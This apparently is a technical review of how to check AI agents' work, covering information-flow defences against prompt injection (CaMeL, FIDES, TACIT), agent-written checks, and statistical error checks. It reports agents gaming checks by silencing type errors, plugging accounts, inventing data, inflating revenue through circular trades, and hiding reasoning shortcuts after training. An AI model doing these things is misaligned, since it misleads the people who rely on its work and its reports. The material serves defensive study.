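Writing typed programs didn't make agents much worse at ordinary work. In simulated airline and shop customer service, three models succeeded 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more often with TACIT than with conventional tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent with TACIT, or five problems. In the customer service tests, between 0.32 and 7.93 per cent of the programs had to be retried, usually only once or twice.

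Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to clearer data formats and to the compiler's error messages. But the agents with TACIT also wrote whole programs instead of issuing single tool calls, which may have helped by itself. A comparison with untyped programs would separate the effect of types from the effect of writing programs.

Protecting the tenant requires a label for trust as well as the wrapper. With the wrapper alone, an agent that may make payments could still send the rent to the fraudster, because the fraudster's account number isn't a secret.

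### CaMeL and FIDES: labels that follow the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks both secrecy and trust while the agent's program runs. One model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. The plan is to read the channel, have the second model find the address, and send the message. A malicious post can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the channel. But it can make the second model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks every tool call against a policy before running it.

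A policy could forbid sending messages to any address that came from the channel, but it would also block messages to Bob's real address, which came from there too. Such false alarms are the main drawback of these systems.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. It can also read the text, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES applies two basic rules, alone or together depending on the tool. A consequential action, such as a payment, must come from a trusted decision, and data may go only to people who have permission to read it.

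FIDES can also use ordinary data types as a security measure. Suppose an agent has to book a meeting if an e-mail asks for one. A second model reads the e-mail and may answer only yes or no. That answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an attacker's instructions, so a policy can let the planning model act on it. An attacker could still change a "no" to a "yes" and cause an unwanted booking. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main experiments because few of the tasks needed it.

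### What each system guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't change the plan and that every tool call obeys the policy. FIDES guarantees that secret data never flows directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. But the agent's choices can still reveal secret information. If an agent reads a confidential test result and then books a heart specialist, anyone who sees the booking can guess what the result was about. According to Costa and colleagues, preventing this would essentially require banning every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent might have read a secret.

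*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee that also covers such choices, but only for a small theoretical language. TACIT also prevents this kind of leak. It lets only pure functions handle the secret, so the agent's program can't choose a specialist based on the test result. But this also means the agent can't make the booking unless the trusted library includes a tool for it.

TACIT checks a program before it runs, while CaMeL applies its policies during the run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that several features of Python, including its lack of fixed types, make strong guarantees about information flow difficult, and recommends a language designed for security. CaMeL may also discover a violation only after the agent has done most of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking CaMeL's whole plan in advance. For example, a company might require approval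 before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. If a plan leaves out the approval, their program finds the faulty sequence of steps and returns it to the planning model for repair. The program can also check that something eventually happens, such as every open ticket being closed, which is hard to express in a policy that checks one tool call at a time.

### The cost in completed tasks

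Researchers usually measure the cost of these defences with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, in which attackers can plant text in the data. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. Planted attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never with the rules on. The table gives the share of tasks that each version completed when there was no attack:

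| | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In banking, the full system completed 46 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. Hiding data in variables, without any rules blocking actions, accounted for 34 of those points. Better models handle the variables better. With o1, a later OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. But many banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent, so a better model can't close the whole gap.

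Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on the 21 messaging tasks, using four models from Anthropic and OpenAI that are newer than o1. Without information-flow rules, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks and ELBA 14 to 18, depending on the model. With the rules, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 and ELBA 8 to 10. ELBA can read data and then write another program instead of planning everything in advance. This helps it complete more tasks, but it takes about three times as long. The two systems also enforced different policies, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

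The newer models resisted every attack in this comparison, even without rules. To test what the rules add when a model falls for an attack, Zhou and colleagues changed ELBA so that any part of the agent that read a planted instruction obeyed it. Without rules, 16–42 per cent of the attacks then succeeded. With rules, all 735 attacks failed for each model, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76 per cent to 40–48 per cent.

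Results from different papers are hard to compare. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 53 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 48 per cent of its messaging tasks, compared with 81 and 69 per cent for CaMeL, though Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' success rates on the benchmark as comparable. They took CaMeL's figures from its original paper. The 69 per cent is within the range that Zhou and colleagues measured for CaMeL under attack with its rules switched off, and far above what they measured with the rules on, so the two systems may not have been tested under equally strict rules.

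### Fewer interruptions and more precise rules

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparing these systems with an unprotected agent is unfair, because in practice many agents ask a person to approve every consequential action. A system that can prove some actions safe needs to ask less often. Labels look much better when systems are compared by how many tasks they complete without human help. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks without help, FIDES completed 50.1 per cent, and the team's own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1 per cent.

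Prudentia is built on FIDES, but it tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can look for a plan that complies with them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an e-mail contains a list of ten jobs, the user approves the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, this approach nearly halved the number of approvals across the benchmark, from 36.8 to 19.2, while the completion rate with approvals fell slightly, from 75.7 to 73.2 per cent. But a user who vouches for an e-mail without reading it carefully also vouches for anything an attacker has hidden in it.

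Labels can also specify more precisely what each source may decide. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, give the example of an agent that copies tables from a PDF into a spreadsheet and then reports on the work in an online project. The PDF may fill the spreadsheet's cells, but only the user may choose the project. Similarly, an e-mail could supply the reference on a rent payment but not the account number. Their checker accepted no unsafe action in 3,746 recorded events, but they have not yet tested it against live attacks.

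A harder problem is that labels accumulate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a language model may combine all its sources in one stream of tokens, which makes it hard to tell which source influenced a particular output. The cautious assumption is that they all did, so an agent that has read one confidential file may be unable to send an ordinary message afterwards.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of this problem, known as label creep, in teams of agents without real language models. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through a central coordinator, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. But no arrangement stopped the spread completely. Someone eventually has to decide that a piece of information is safe to release. For example,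 the average of 500 salaries is probably harmless, but a program that only combines labels will treat it as just as secret as each salary.

### Gaps in the guarantee

Even a sound type system leaves several ways for things to go wrong:

- **Timing.** A pure function can't send a message, but it can take longer for one secret than for another. Someone who measures the delay could learn a little about the secret. TACIT and FIDES both leave such channels out of their guarantees.
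- **External commands.** If the agent's program starts another program, Scala's types no longer apply to what that program does. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only a short list of specific commands, and running the whole system in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can use.
- **The trusted library.** TACIT's programmers can mark library code as safe, which exempts it from the rules. If they wrongly mark a function that saves a copy of its input to an ordinary file, agents can leak secrets through it without any compiler error.
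- **The compiler.** *LACUNA* (2026), which also compiles every piece of code an agent writes before running it, states that its guarantee is the soundness of the compiler. A bug in the compiler could therefore let unsafe code through.
- **The policy.** TACIT wraps only files in folders that someone has designated as secret. If a user saves a password list in another folder, the agent can read and publish it.

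### Safe actions and correct results

These guarantees cover what an agent does, not whether its reasoning is right. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent must change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. In a run that Costa and colleagues describe, FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The agent decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The rules allowed this because the agent hadn't read the untrusted text.

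Safety also does not guarantee that the work gets done. Santos-Grueiro's system checks who had the authority to choose each part of an action. In 400 trials on software projects, it let no unauthorised action through, but the agents safely completed only 231 of the tasks. Santos-Grueiro adds that a change to a program can be wrong even if the agent was authorised to make every part of it.

Types in TACIT guarantee much less about a result than types in Lean do. The type "a function from text to text that uses no capabilities" fits a function that summarizes a contract well, one that summarizes it badly and one that returns a blank page. Attackers can exploit this. Costa and colleagues note that planted text can make a model produce an empty summary without breaking a rule about who may read what.

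Hiding data from an agent can make mistakes harder to find. An agent using TACIT never sees the summary it requested, so it can't notice if the summary leaves out a clause of the contract. The user, or the trusted model that can read the contract, has to check the summary.

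## When the agent supplies the types, units or checks itself

In TACIT, people write the library and the rules, and the agent can't change either. Elsewhere the agent often supplies part of the check, such as the unit labels, the type annotations, the tests or the figures that a balance check adds up. Faulty work can then pass if the agent repeats its mistake in the check, or if it changes the check because that is easier than fixing the work.

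Suppose an agent orders a kitchen worktop from a plan that gives the length as 1,200 millimetres, but mislabels the length as 1,200 cm. A unit checker correctly converts that to 12 metres and doesn't catch the mistake. If the agent also writes a test that compares the order with its own notes, the test passes because the notes contain the same mistake. To expose the error, the check needs something the agent didn't write, such as the unit stored in the plan file or the width of the kitchen.

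Shared mistakes like this lower a check's recall. In the earlier example, 80 of the agent's 100 results were correct and a unit check caught 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so a result that passed had a 91 per cent chance of being correct. If the agent's labels repeat the mistake in half of the cases that the check would have caught, recall drops to 30 per cent and a result that passes has an 85 per cent chance of being correct.

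### Type checks that agents switch off

In TypeScript, an agent can silence a type error by using the type "any", without changing what the program does. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) measured how often agents use "any". The study compared 545 type-related pull requests by five coding agents with 269 by people. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject.

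On average, the agents added "any" 2.16 times per request and the people 0.24 times. The agents also made more use of two other ways to bypass type checks. A type assertion makes the compiler treat a value as having whatever type the programmer names, and a non-null assertion makes it assume that a value is never empty. Among the agents, Cursor added about 2.5 uses of "any" for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

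The ninefold figure may overstate the difference in habits. It is a count of uses per request, not per line, and the agents' requests may have involved more typed code, since they contained at least twice as many kinds of advanced type feature. The two groups may also not be comparable, because the filters that picked out type-related requests kept 1.6 per cent of the agents' TypeScript requests and 5.3 per cent of the people's. Some uses of "any" are reasonable, for instance when a program receives data in an undocumented form. Lee and colleagues didn't test how many of the additions caused bugs, or whether the agents made them to silence an error.

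The study's acceptance figures are easy to misread. Maintainers accepted 45.8 per cent of the agents' requests and only 25.3 per cent of the people's, which looks as if reviewers preferred the agents' code. But they had not yet decided on most of the human requests:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Neither | 11.6% | 72.1% |
| Accepted, as a share of those decided | 52% | 91% |

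The order reverses among decided requests. This doesn't prove that the people's code was better, because the comparison includes only about 75 human requests, and the undecided ones may be different. Neither comparison shows whether "any" influenced a decision. That would require comparing similar requests with and without it.

### Checks that agents write for their own programs

An agent may also write checks in good faith that test the wrong things. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had agents write programs that then ran without a model. The agents also had to list what each program relied on and write a check for every item. The five tasks were to play the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo and the survival game Craftax, adjust the number of servers behind a simulated online service, and compile a daily report from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps.

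The team then changed each environment, for example by altering what an action did or what an app's response meant, and ran every program ten times under each change. They counted a failure when a program's performance fell below half its original level. A detector counted as missing the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half the ten runs.

For comparison, the team used two detectors that the agents had not written. The outcome rule raised an alarm when the number of successes, such as rescues in Seaquest, fell below half of the program's normal average. The general monitor learned the usual ranges of many simple statistics from 20 normal runs, and raised an alarm when a statistic left its range. The table gives the share of failures that each detector missed, for programs by OpenAI's Codex agent:

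| Task | Failures | Program's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Servers | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The agents' own checks missed more than half of the failures in four of the five tasks. These percentages are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures, and only the AppWorld figure is clearly above half once this is taken into account. Repeating the test with 16 new AppWorld programs gave 95 per cent. The general monitor's perfect score on Craftax means little, since it also raised alarms on 68 per cent of normal days.

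One Seaquest program shows how a correct check can miss a total failure. In the game, a submarine picks up and rescues divers. The program checked that touching a diver raised the number on board by one. In the changed game, divers turned and swam away when the submarine came within 40 pixels. The submarine chased them but never touched one, so the check had nothing to test. Steering, firing and oxygen worked as usual, so the other checks passed. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to none, but the program's checks raised no alarm in any of the ten games. The general monitor raised an alarm in all ten, because the number of divers on board had stopped changing at its usual rate.

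A check that never applies looks the same as one that always passes, unless someone counts how often it applies. Cao and colleagues tried counting this in their Seaquest records. Alarms based only on how often each check failed, compared with normal games, still missed 61 per cent of the failures. Adding how often each check passed cut the misses to 15 per cent, with false alarms in about 4 per cent of normal games. The team had chosen these settings on the same data. With the settings fixed, the method missed 11 to 20 per cent of failures in other groups of Codex programs, but 48 per cent in programs by six other models. Any report on a formal check should therefore state how many items the check applied to as well as how many it flagged.

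### Telling the agent what its checks are for

The instructions were part of the problem. For the games, the team had asked for checks on what the program's rules relied on, without mentioning that the program would later run unattended. The team added a paragraph explaining that the agent could be called back for repairs only if the program raised an alarm.

With the new paragraph, the share of failures that Codex's checks missed fell from 69 to 6 per cent in Seaquest and from 95 to 0 per cent in AppWorld. All 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit. Without these progress checks, the programs would have missed 70 per cent of the failures, about as many as before. False alarms rose from 6 to 10 per cent of normal games.

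In AppWorld, a program can't determine whether its report is correct, so Codex compared answers that should agree. For example, requesting a filtered list from an app should return the same entries as requesting the whole list and then filtering it. Like a balance check, this comparison exposes an inconsistency without requiring the right answer.

The explanation didn't reliably help three open models, whose checks still missed 84 to 100 per cent of the AppWorld failures. A team that asks an agent to write its own checks should explain their purpose but also test them by introducing faults.

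The missed failures mattered because the agent could have repaired most of them. When called without a hint about what had changed, Codex repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that its programs had not reported, and all 92 unreported failures in the server and AppWorld tasks. The team also replayed ten-day Seaquest deployments in which the game changed before the fourth day. The programs achieved 35 per cent of their normal results without repairs, 46 per cent with repairs triggered by their own checks, and 81 per cent with repairs triggered by the general monitor.

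The general monitor has a drawback too, because it often raises needless alarms. In Seaquest, Kangaroo and the server task, it raised an alarm in 52 to 69 per cent of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. In the server task, it remained the better choice unless each repair session used resources worth more than 3.7 days of the program's full output. The outcome rule raised far fewer needless alarms, so it is the better first choice wherever a program can measure its own success.

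### Accounts that balance because of a false entry

A balance check is especially easy to satisfy with a false input. Suppose a company's books show 48,200 euros in the bank, but the bank statement shows 47,000. An agent should look for the missing payment or report the difference, but it could instead record 1,200 euros of "sundry expenses" that nobody spent. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction, including this false one, as two equal sides, so the books still balance and now match the statement. Accountants call such an entry a plug. *How to identify AI errors in financial models*, published by the British accountancy body ICAEW, recommends checking AI-built balance sheets for plugs.

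*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models try to reconcile documents that can't be reconciled. It gave models bundles of invoices, bank statements and other papers from invented businesses, and asked for journal entries and a balance sheet. Of the 710 bundles, 230 contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice with the wrong total. For these, the correct answer was to identify the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty.

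In one experiment, a program added up the model's entries, compared the totals with the balance sheet the model had reported, and returned any differences. The model could then revise its answer once. On ordinary bundles, this raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for three models. But the share of contradictions the models correctly identified fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. This part of the experiment had only 23 contradictory bundles, so the falls amount to about 3, 4 and 12 bundles, and only the last is large. Tumpati and colleagues suggest that a list of differences pushes a model to make the figures agree when it should question the documents. They didn't score the entries for contradictory bundles, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model invented an entry.

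The program compared two things the same model had written, so it could detect inconsistency but not a lack of evidence. In a related test, 52 per cent of Gemini's entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations lowered that figure by only 1.4 points, whereas removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26. A check on the books should therefore also look up each cited document and compare its amount, date and parties with those in the entry.

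Comparing an agent's figures with an accountant's can reveal errors that internal checks miss. In AccountingBench, a benchmark made by the company Penrose, agents had to close the monthly books of a real software company for a year. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of a human accountant's after the first month, but later they were off by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars. The article attributes this to transactions that the models put in the wrong category or recorded too early and didn't correct afterwards, and it doesn't mention plugs.

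Those models are now old, but accounting remains difficult for agents. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine models on realistic bookkeeping tasks. The best met 56.4 per cent of the grading criteria, and no model completed more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts.

An agent can make accounts misleading without a false entry. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents ran a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. Under pressure to meet targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that inflated revenue or net income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. Such trades have two willing parties and matching records, so they would pass a check that the books balance. A better check would subtract what each company sold to a partner and later bought back.

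### Invented data in a valid form

Agents also invent data when they get none from a tool. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined a flight-search assistant. In one conversation, the assistant never ran its search for flights payable with points. When the user asked for those under 10,800 points, it produced a table of made-up flights, although 27 real ones existed. The table fitted the schema, and the assistant sorted and filtered the invented rows in later answers. Another version of the system returned no rows, so the failure was easy to see.

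Of 1,275 answers for which the system had delivered data, only 5 contained invented tables and 25 contained real rows with garbled or missing details. Schema checks wouldn't catch the invented tables, but a program could compare each row with the stored search results, or copy the rows directly so that the model doesn't have to retype them.

In earth science, *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes agents that responded to a failed download by putting random numbers in variables named as if they held climate or weather model output. A static checker now stops the run when it finds this pattern. In one literature review, 7 of 21 cited identifiers had never appeared in the agent's search results, so a program now compares every identifier with the sources the agent retrieved. The identifier check is more general because it tests where a value came from and doesn't depend on recognising a particular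 way of inventing it.

### Training an agent to pass

Developers often train models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. This encourages any way of passing equally, whether or not the work is correct. Suppose again that 80 of an agent's 100 results are correct, and that a check flags 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 88 results that pass, 91 per cent are correct. Now suppose that after training all 12 flagged results pass, but only six are correct and the other six are wrong in ways the check can't detect. All 100 results now pass and 86 are correct, so the agent has improved, but a pass is weaker evidence of correctness than before.

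Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a related problem. A training run accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Letting an agent revise its work until a check passes can have the same effect, even without training. This may be why so many of the extra Lean translations that compiled after feedback had the wrong meaning. A team should therefore record the result of the first attempt as well as the last, and look more closely at work that passed only after many revisions.

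Training can also teach the form of a good answer without its substance. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, trained a small model to look for errors in the tax filings of invented Brazilian companies. After learning from verified examples, it wrote perfectly formatted reports but found no errors itself. After further training with rewards computed by a program, it still reported no findings of its own in any of the 30 test runs.

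### Making checks more independent

The most direct remedy is to take labels from a source the agent can't edit. For units, that source could be a message format or a shared library, like the ones SA4U and Phriky use. For an account number, it could be the signed lease. But such sources cover only some of the values in a program, and someone has to keep them correct. For the remaining values, the agent should have to cite the document and passage that gives the unit, so that a person or program can look it up.

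Escape hatches are easier to control. A team can forbid them entirely, as TACIT's safe mode does, or count them before and after each change and require a reason for any increase. The count should cover type assertions and similar features as well as "any", or the agent may switch from one to another. It should also cover changes to the checker's settings. A total ban is simpler to enforce, but it can block legitimate code that handles data of unknown form. TypeScript has a safer type for such data, called "unknown", which accepts any value but requires the program to test it before using it.

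Having a fresh session of the same model write the checks seems to help little. Cao and colleagues asked both the agent that wrote each Seaquest program and a fresh session of the same model to write a monitor for it. The original agents' monitors missed 25 per cent of the failures, and the fresh sessions' monitors missed 27 per cent. Both did much better than the checks that the agents had written along with their programs, so making the monitor a separate task seems to matter more than giving it to a separate session. A different model or a person might miss different failures, but the study didn't test that.

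Asking for more checks isn't enough either. When the team told those writing the monitors to cover every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8 per cent of normal games.

Rules written by people also need maintenance. In one of Theodoro and Theodoro's tests, delivery stamps gave the month by name, a format the rules couldn't parse. The rules missed all 15 errors that depended on those dates, whereas an agent found all 15. Adding the format to the rules would fix this, but someone first has to notice that it's missing.

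The agent shouldn't decide whether a check runs. In Theodoro and Theodoro's first study, a rules engine found the errors it was designed for in 28 of 30 companies. Two agents had the same engine as a tool, and their instructions mentioned it, but they reported only 58 and 53 per cent of such errors. In about 40 per cent of runs, they used up their 60 tool calls without reporting anything. The agents could also open a file that contained hints about the errors, so they might have done even worse without it. Theodoro and Theodoro therefore changed the system so that the engine always runs first and doesn't use up the agent's tool calls. The engine does raise some false alarms, but there were only 11 across the 30 companies.

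The scoring program also recomputes the evidence from the filings rather than taking it from the agent's report. It counts a finding only if the report cites the record that contains the error, so a report that listed every kind of error without citing any records scored zero.

Finally, a team can keep some checks out of training and out of the agent's sight. If violations of the visible checks fall while violations of the hidden ones stay the same, the agent has probably learned to pass the visible checks rather than to do better work. An experiment by Cao and colleagues shows why the test has to use new cases. They showed agents recordings of their programs failing and then asked the agents for monitors. The monitors missed 4 per cent of failures under changes that the agents had seen, but 19 per cent under new ones.

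An agent can't use hidden checks to correct its work, so some errors that they could have prevented will reach the final result. They also become less reliable with use. If a team keeps choosing the version of an agent that does best on the hidden checks, it is selecting for passing those checks as well, and it will eventually need new ones.

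## Measuring what a check adds to open-ended review

A check that finds many errors is still of little use if a reviewer would have found them anyway. Its value depends on the errors it finds that review misses, and on how much time people lose to its false alarms. A team can measure both by running the check and the reviewer on the same work.

### The experiment

An evaluator can measure what a check adds using 100 pieces of an agent's work with one known error each, and at least as many correct pieces. The evaluator runs the check on all of them and also gives them all to a reviewer who hasn't seen the check's results. The evaluator then counts the errors found by both, by only the check, by only the reviewer, and by neither, and separately counts the false alarms on the correct pieces.

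Suppose the reviewer finds 60 of the errors and the check finds 30. The number they find together is 60 + 30 minus the number that both found:

| Overlap | Found by both | Found only by the check | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer finds everything the check finds | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| The two are independent | 18 | 12 | 72 |
| They find entirely different errors | 0 | 30 | 90 |

If the check and the reviewer find errors independently, the check finds 30 per cent of the 40 errors that the reviewer missed, which is 12, for a total of 72. In practice, glaring errors are easy for both to find, which moves the total down towards 60. If the check covers something that reviewers rarely look at, the total moves up towards 90. You can't tell which case applies from the two recall figures alone.

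The sample has to be fairly large. If the check finds 12 errors that open-ended review missed in a sample of 100 errors, the true share of such errors is probably between 7 and 20 per cent. If it finds no such errors in a sample of 30, the true share could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

A reviewer who sees the check's report is also worth testing, because they might dismiss correct flags, or trust the check and read less carefully. The combination could then find fewer errors than the table suggests.

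The known errors can be natural ones that an agent or a person really made, or seeded ones that the team plants. With seeded errors, the team knows exactly what there is to find. As *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out, a reviewer with web access also can't look them up, although it could find the original document and compare the two. But seeded errors may be unlike the ones agents make. Natural errors are realistic, but nobody has a complete list of them, so a good experiment uses both kinds.

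Each study below covers only part of this design. Studies of published papers show which errors human reviewers let through, but not which ones they caught. Most benchmarks of model reviewers include no formal check. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira found that their eight checks on factory simulations caught 53 per cent of the silent errors and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of valid simulation models, but they had no open-ended reviewer for comparison.

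### Recalculating p-values

Psychology has good evidence on what human reviewers miss, because its papers report many numbers that a program can check. A typical result is written "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, and by convention a value below .05 counts as statistically significant. The test statistic (2.0) and the degrees of freedom (28, which depends on the sample size) determine the p-value, so the three numbers must agree.

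Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program called statcheck to test this. It works in four steps:

1. It converts an article to plain text.
2. It searches for results written in the standard style of the American Psychological Association.
3. It recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
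4. It compares this with the reported value, allowing for rounding.

The allowance for rounding matters in the example above, where a t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which contradicts "p < .05". But 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, which gives .0498, so statcheck accepts the result. Statcheck would reject "F(1, 23) = 4.5, p = .23", because the correct p-value is .045. This error is a gross inconsistency because correcting it makes the result significant.

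Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 258,105 results in 16,695 articles from eight major journals. Half of the articles had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* found an inconsistency in 63 per cent of articles and a gross one in 20.5 per cent. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found at least one inconsistency in 67 of 173 articles.

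These errors were in print, so reviewers had either missed them or not insisted on a correction. The counts don't show what share of errors peer review catches, because nobody recorded the ones reviewers caught. The same limit applies to Gao and colleagues' study, in which type checkers caught 15 per cent of public JavaScript bugs.

*Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* is the most direct test of adding a formal check to human review. It compared two journals that began using statcheck during peer review with two similar journals that didn't, across more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell steeply in the journals that used it. The journals chose whether to adopt statcheck, so something else may have contributed to the decline. The study also counted only the kind of error that statcheck checks for.

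### The dispute over statcheck's false alarms

Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, objected after statcheck flagged 18 results in one of Schmidt's own papers. Four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. The paper had used a standard correction that raises the p-value when the data violate an assumption of the test. As is customary, it reported the corrected p-value with the original degrees of freedom, so the numbers didn't match. A paper that wrongly left out the correction would have passed. So statcheck's rule isn't an invariant for corrected results.

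The program's developers responded with *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They found that corrections were more common than they had thought, but didn't explain the high rate of inconsistencies. They estimated that, depending on its settings, statcheck had a recall of 85.3 to 100 per cent and passed 96 to 100 per cent of correct results. Schmidt calculated from the same data that its recall was only 52 per cent and that only 60 per cent of its flags were right.

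Both sets of figures can be true. Statcheck couldn't read 435 of 1,120 results, and the two recall figures probably differ because the developers left unreadable results out of their calculation. Schmidt estimated that statcheck missed 27 errors in all. Among the results it could read, it raised 29 correct flags and 19 false alarms. The false alarms were less than 3 per cent of the correct results, which agrees with the developers' figure. But only about 5 per cent of the results were wrong, so 40 per cent of the flags were false even at this low rate.

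Because errors are rare, overall accuracy is also a poor measure. Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, reports that the program is 96.2 to 99.9 per cent accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would have been correct for about 95 per cent of the 1,120 results.

Results that a check can't read remain a problem. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) showed that statcheck skips a result if it has a semicolon in place of a comma, or an effect size before the p-value. It also mistakes some other statistics for a chi-square test. Böschen has written a competing program, but the examples are easy to verify. Someone who controls an agent's output can avoid most of these errors by having the agent put each statistic in a labelled field, so that the check doesn't have to find it in prose.

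### The GRIM test

An even simpler check needs only a mean and a sample size. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) gives the example of 28 people who each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7. The total of their answers must be a whole number. If a paper reports their mean as 5.19, the total should be 28 × 5.19 = 145.32. The nearest possible totals are 145, which gives a mean of 5.18, and 146, which gives 5.21, so no set of answers has a mean that rounds to 5.19.

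The test's recall depends on the sample size. A mean with two decimal places has 100 possible endings, but a sample of N people can produce only about N of them, so a randomly wrong mean has about an N in 100 chance of passing. That chance is 28 per cent for 28 people and 75 per cent for 75. With 100 people or more, the test can't detect any errors. The test is more likely to flag a paper with several errors, because the chance that six wrong means from a sample of 75 all pass is 0.75⁶, or 18 per cent.

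The same reasoning applies to percentages. If an agent reports that 29.3 per cent of 200 customers were satisfied, it has made a mistake, because each customer counts for half a per cent and the figure must end in .0 or .5. The GRIM test is for cases where only the summary is available. Someone who has the customers' answers should recalculate the percentage instead.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles, of which 71 had data that the GRIM test could check. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible value. They requested the data for the 21 most serious cases and got enough information to examine nine. All nine had reporting errors, and eight had errors of the kind that GRIM tests for.

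Often the mean was right and the sample size was wrong, because researchers had excluded some participants without updating the count. In one case, a spreadsheet formula used the wrong cells and included one group's mean as a data point in another group. Like a balance check, the test proves that the numbers conflict but doesn't show which one is wrong.

Brown and Heathers also raised a false alarm by mistaking an average over several questions for the answer to a single question. The nine cases don't give a general rate of false alarms, because they came from the most suspicious papers and from authors willing to cooperate.

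### How much model reviewers find

The best-known test on natural errors is SPOT, which Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) presented in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. It has 91 errors in 83 papers, all acknowledged by the papers' own authors. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of them, and only 6.1 per cent of its flags matched a known error. The 6.1 per cent may be a little low, because any real error missing from the test's list counted as a false alarm.

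In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI review on 29 of these errors, all in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 per cent of them, while a system that divides a paper into segments and reviews each in depth found 89.7 per cent.

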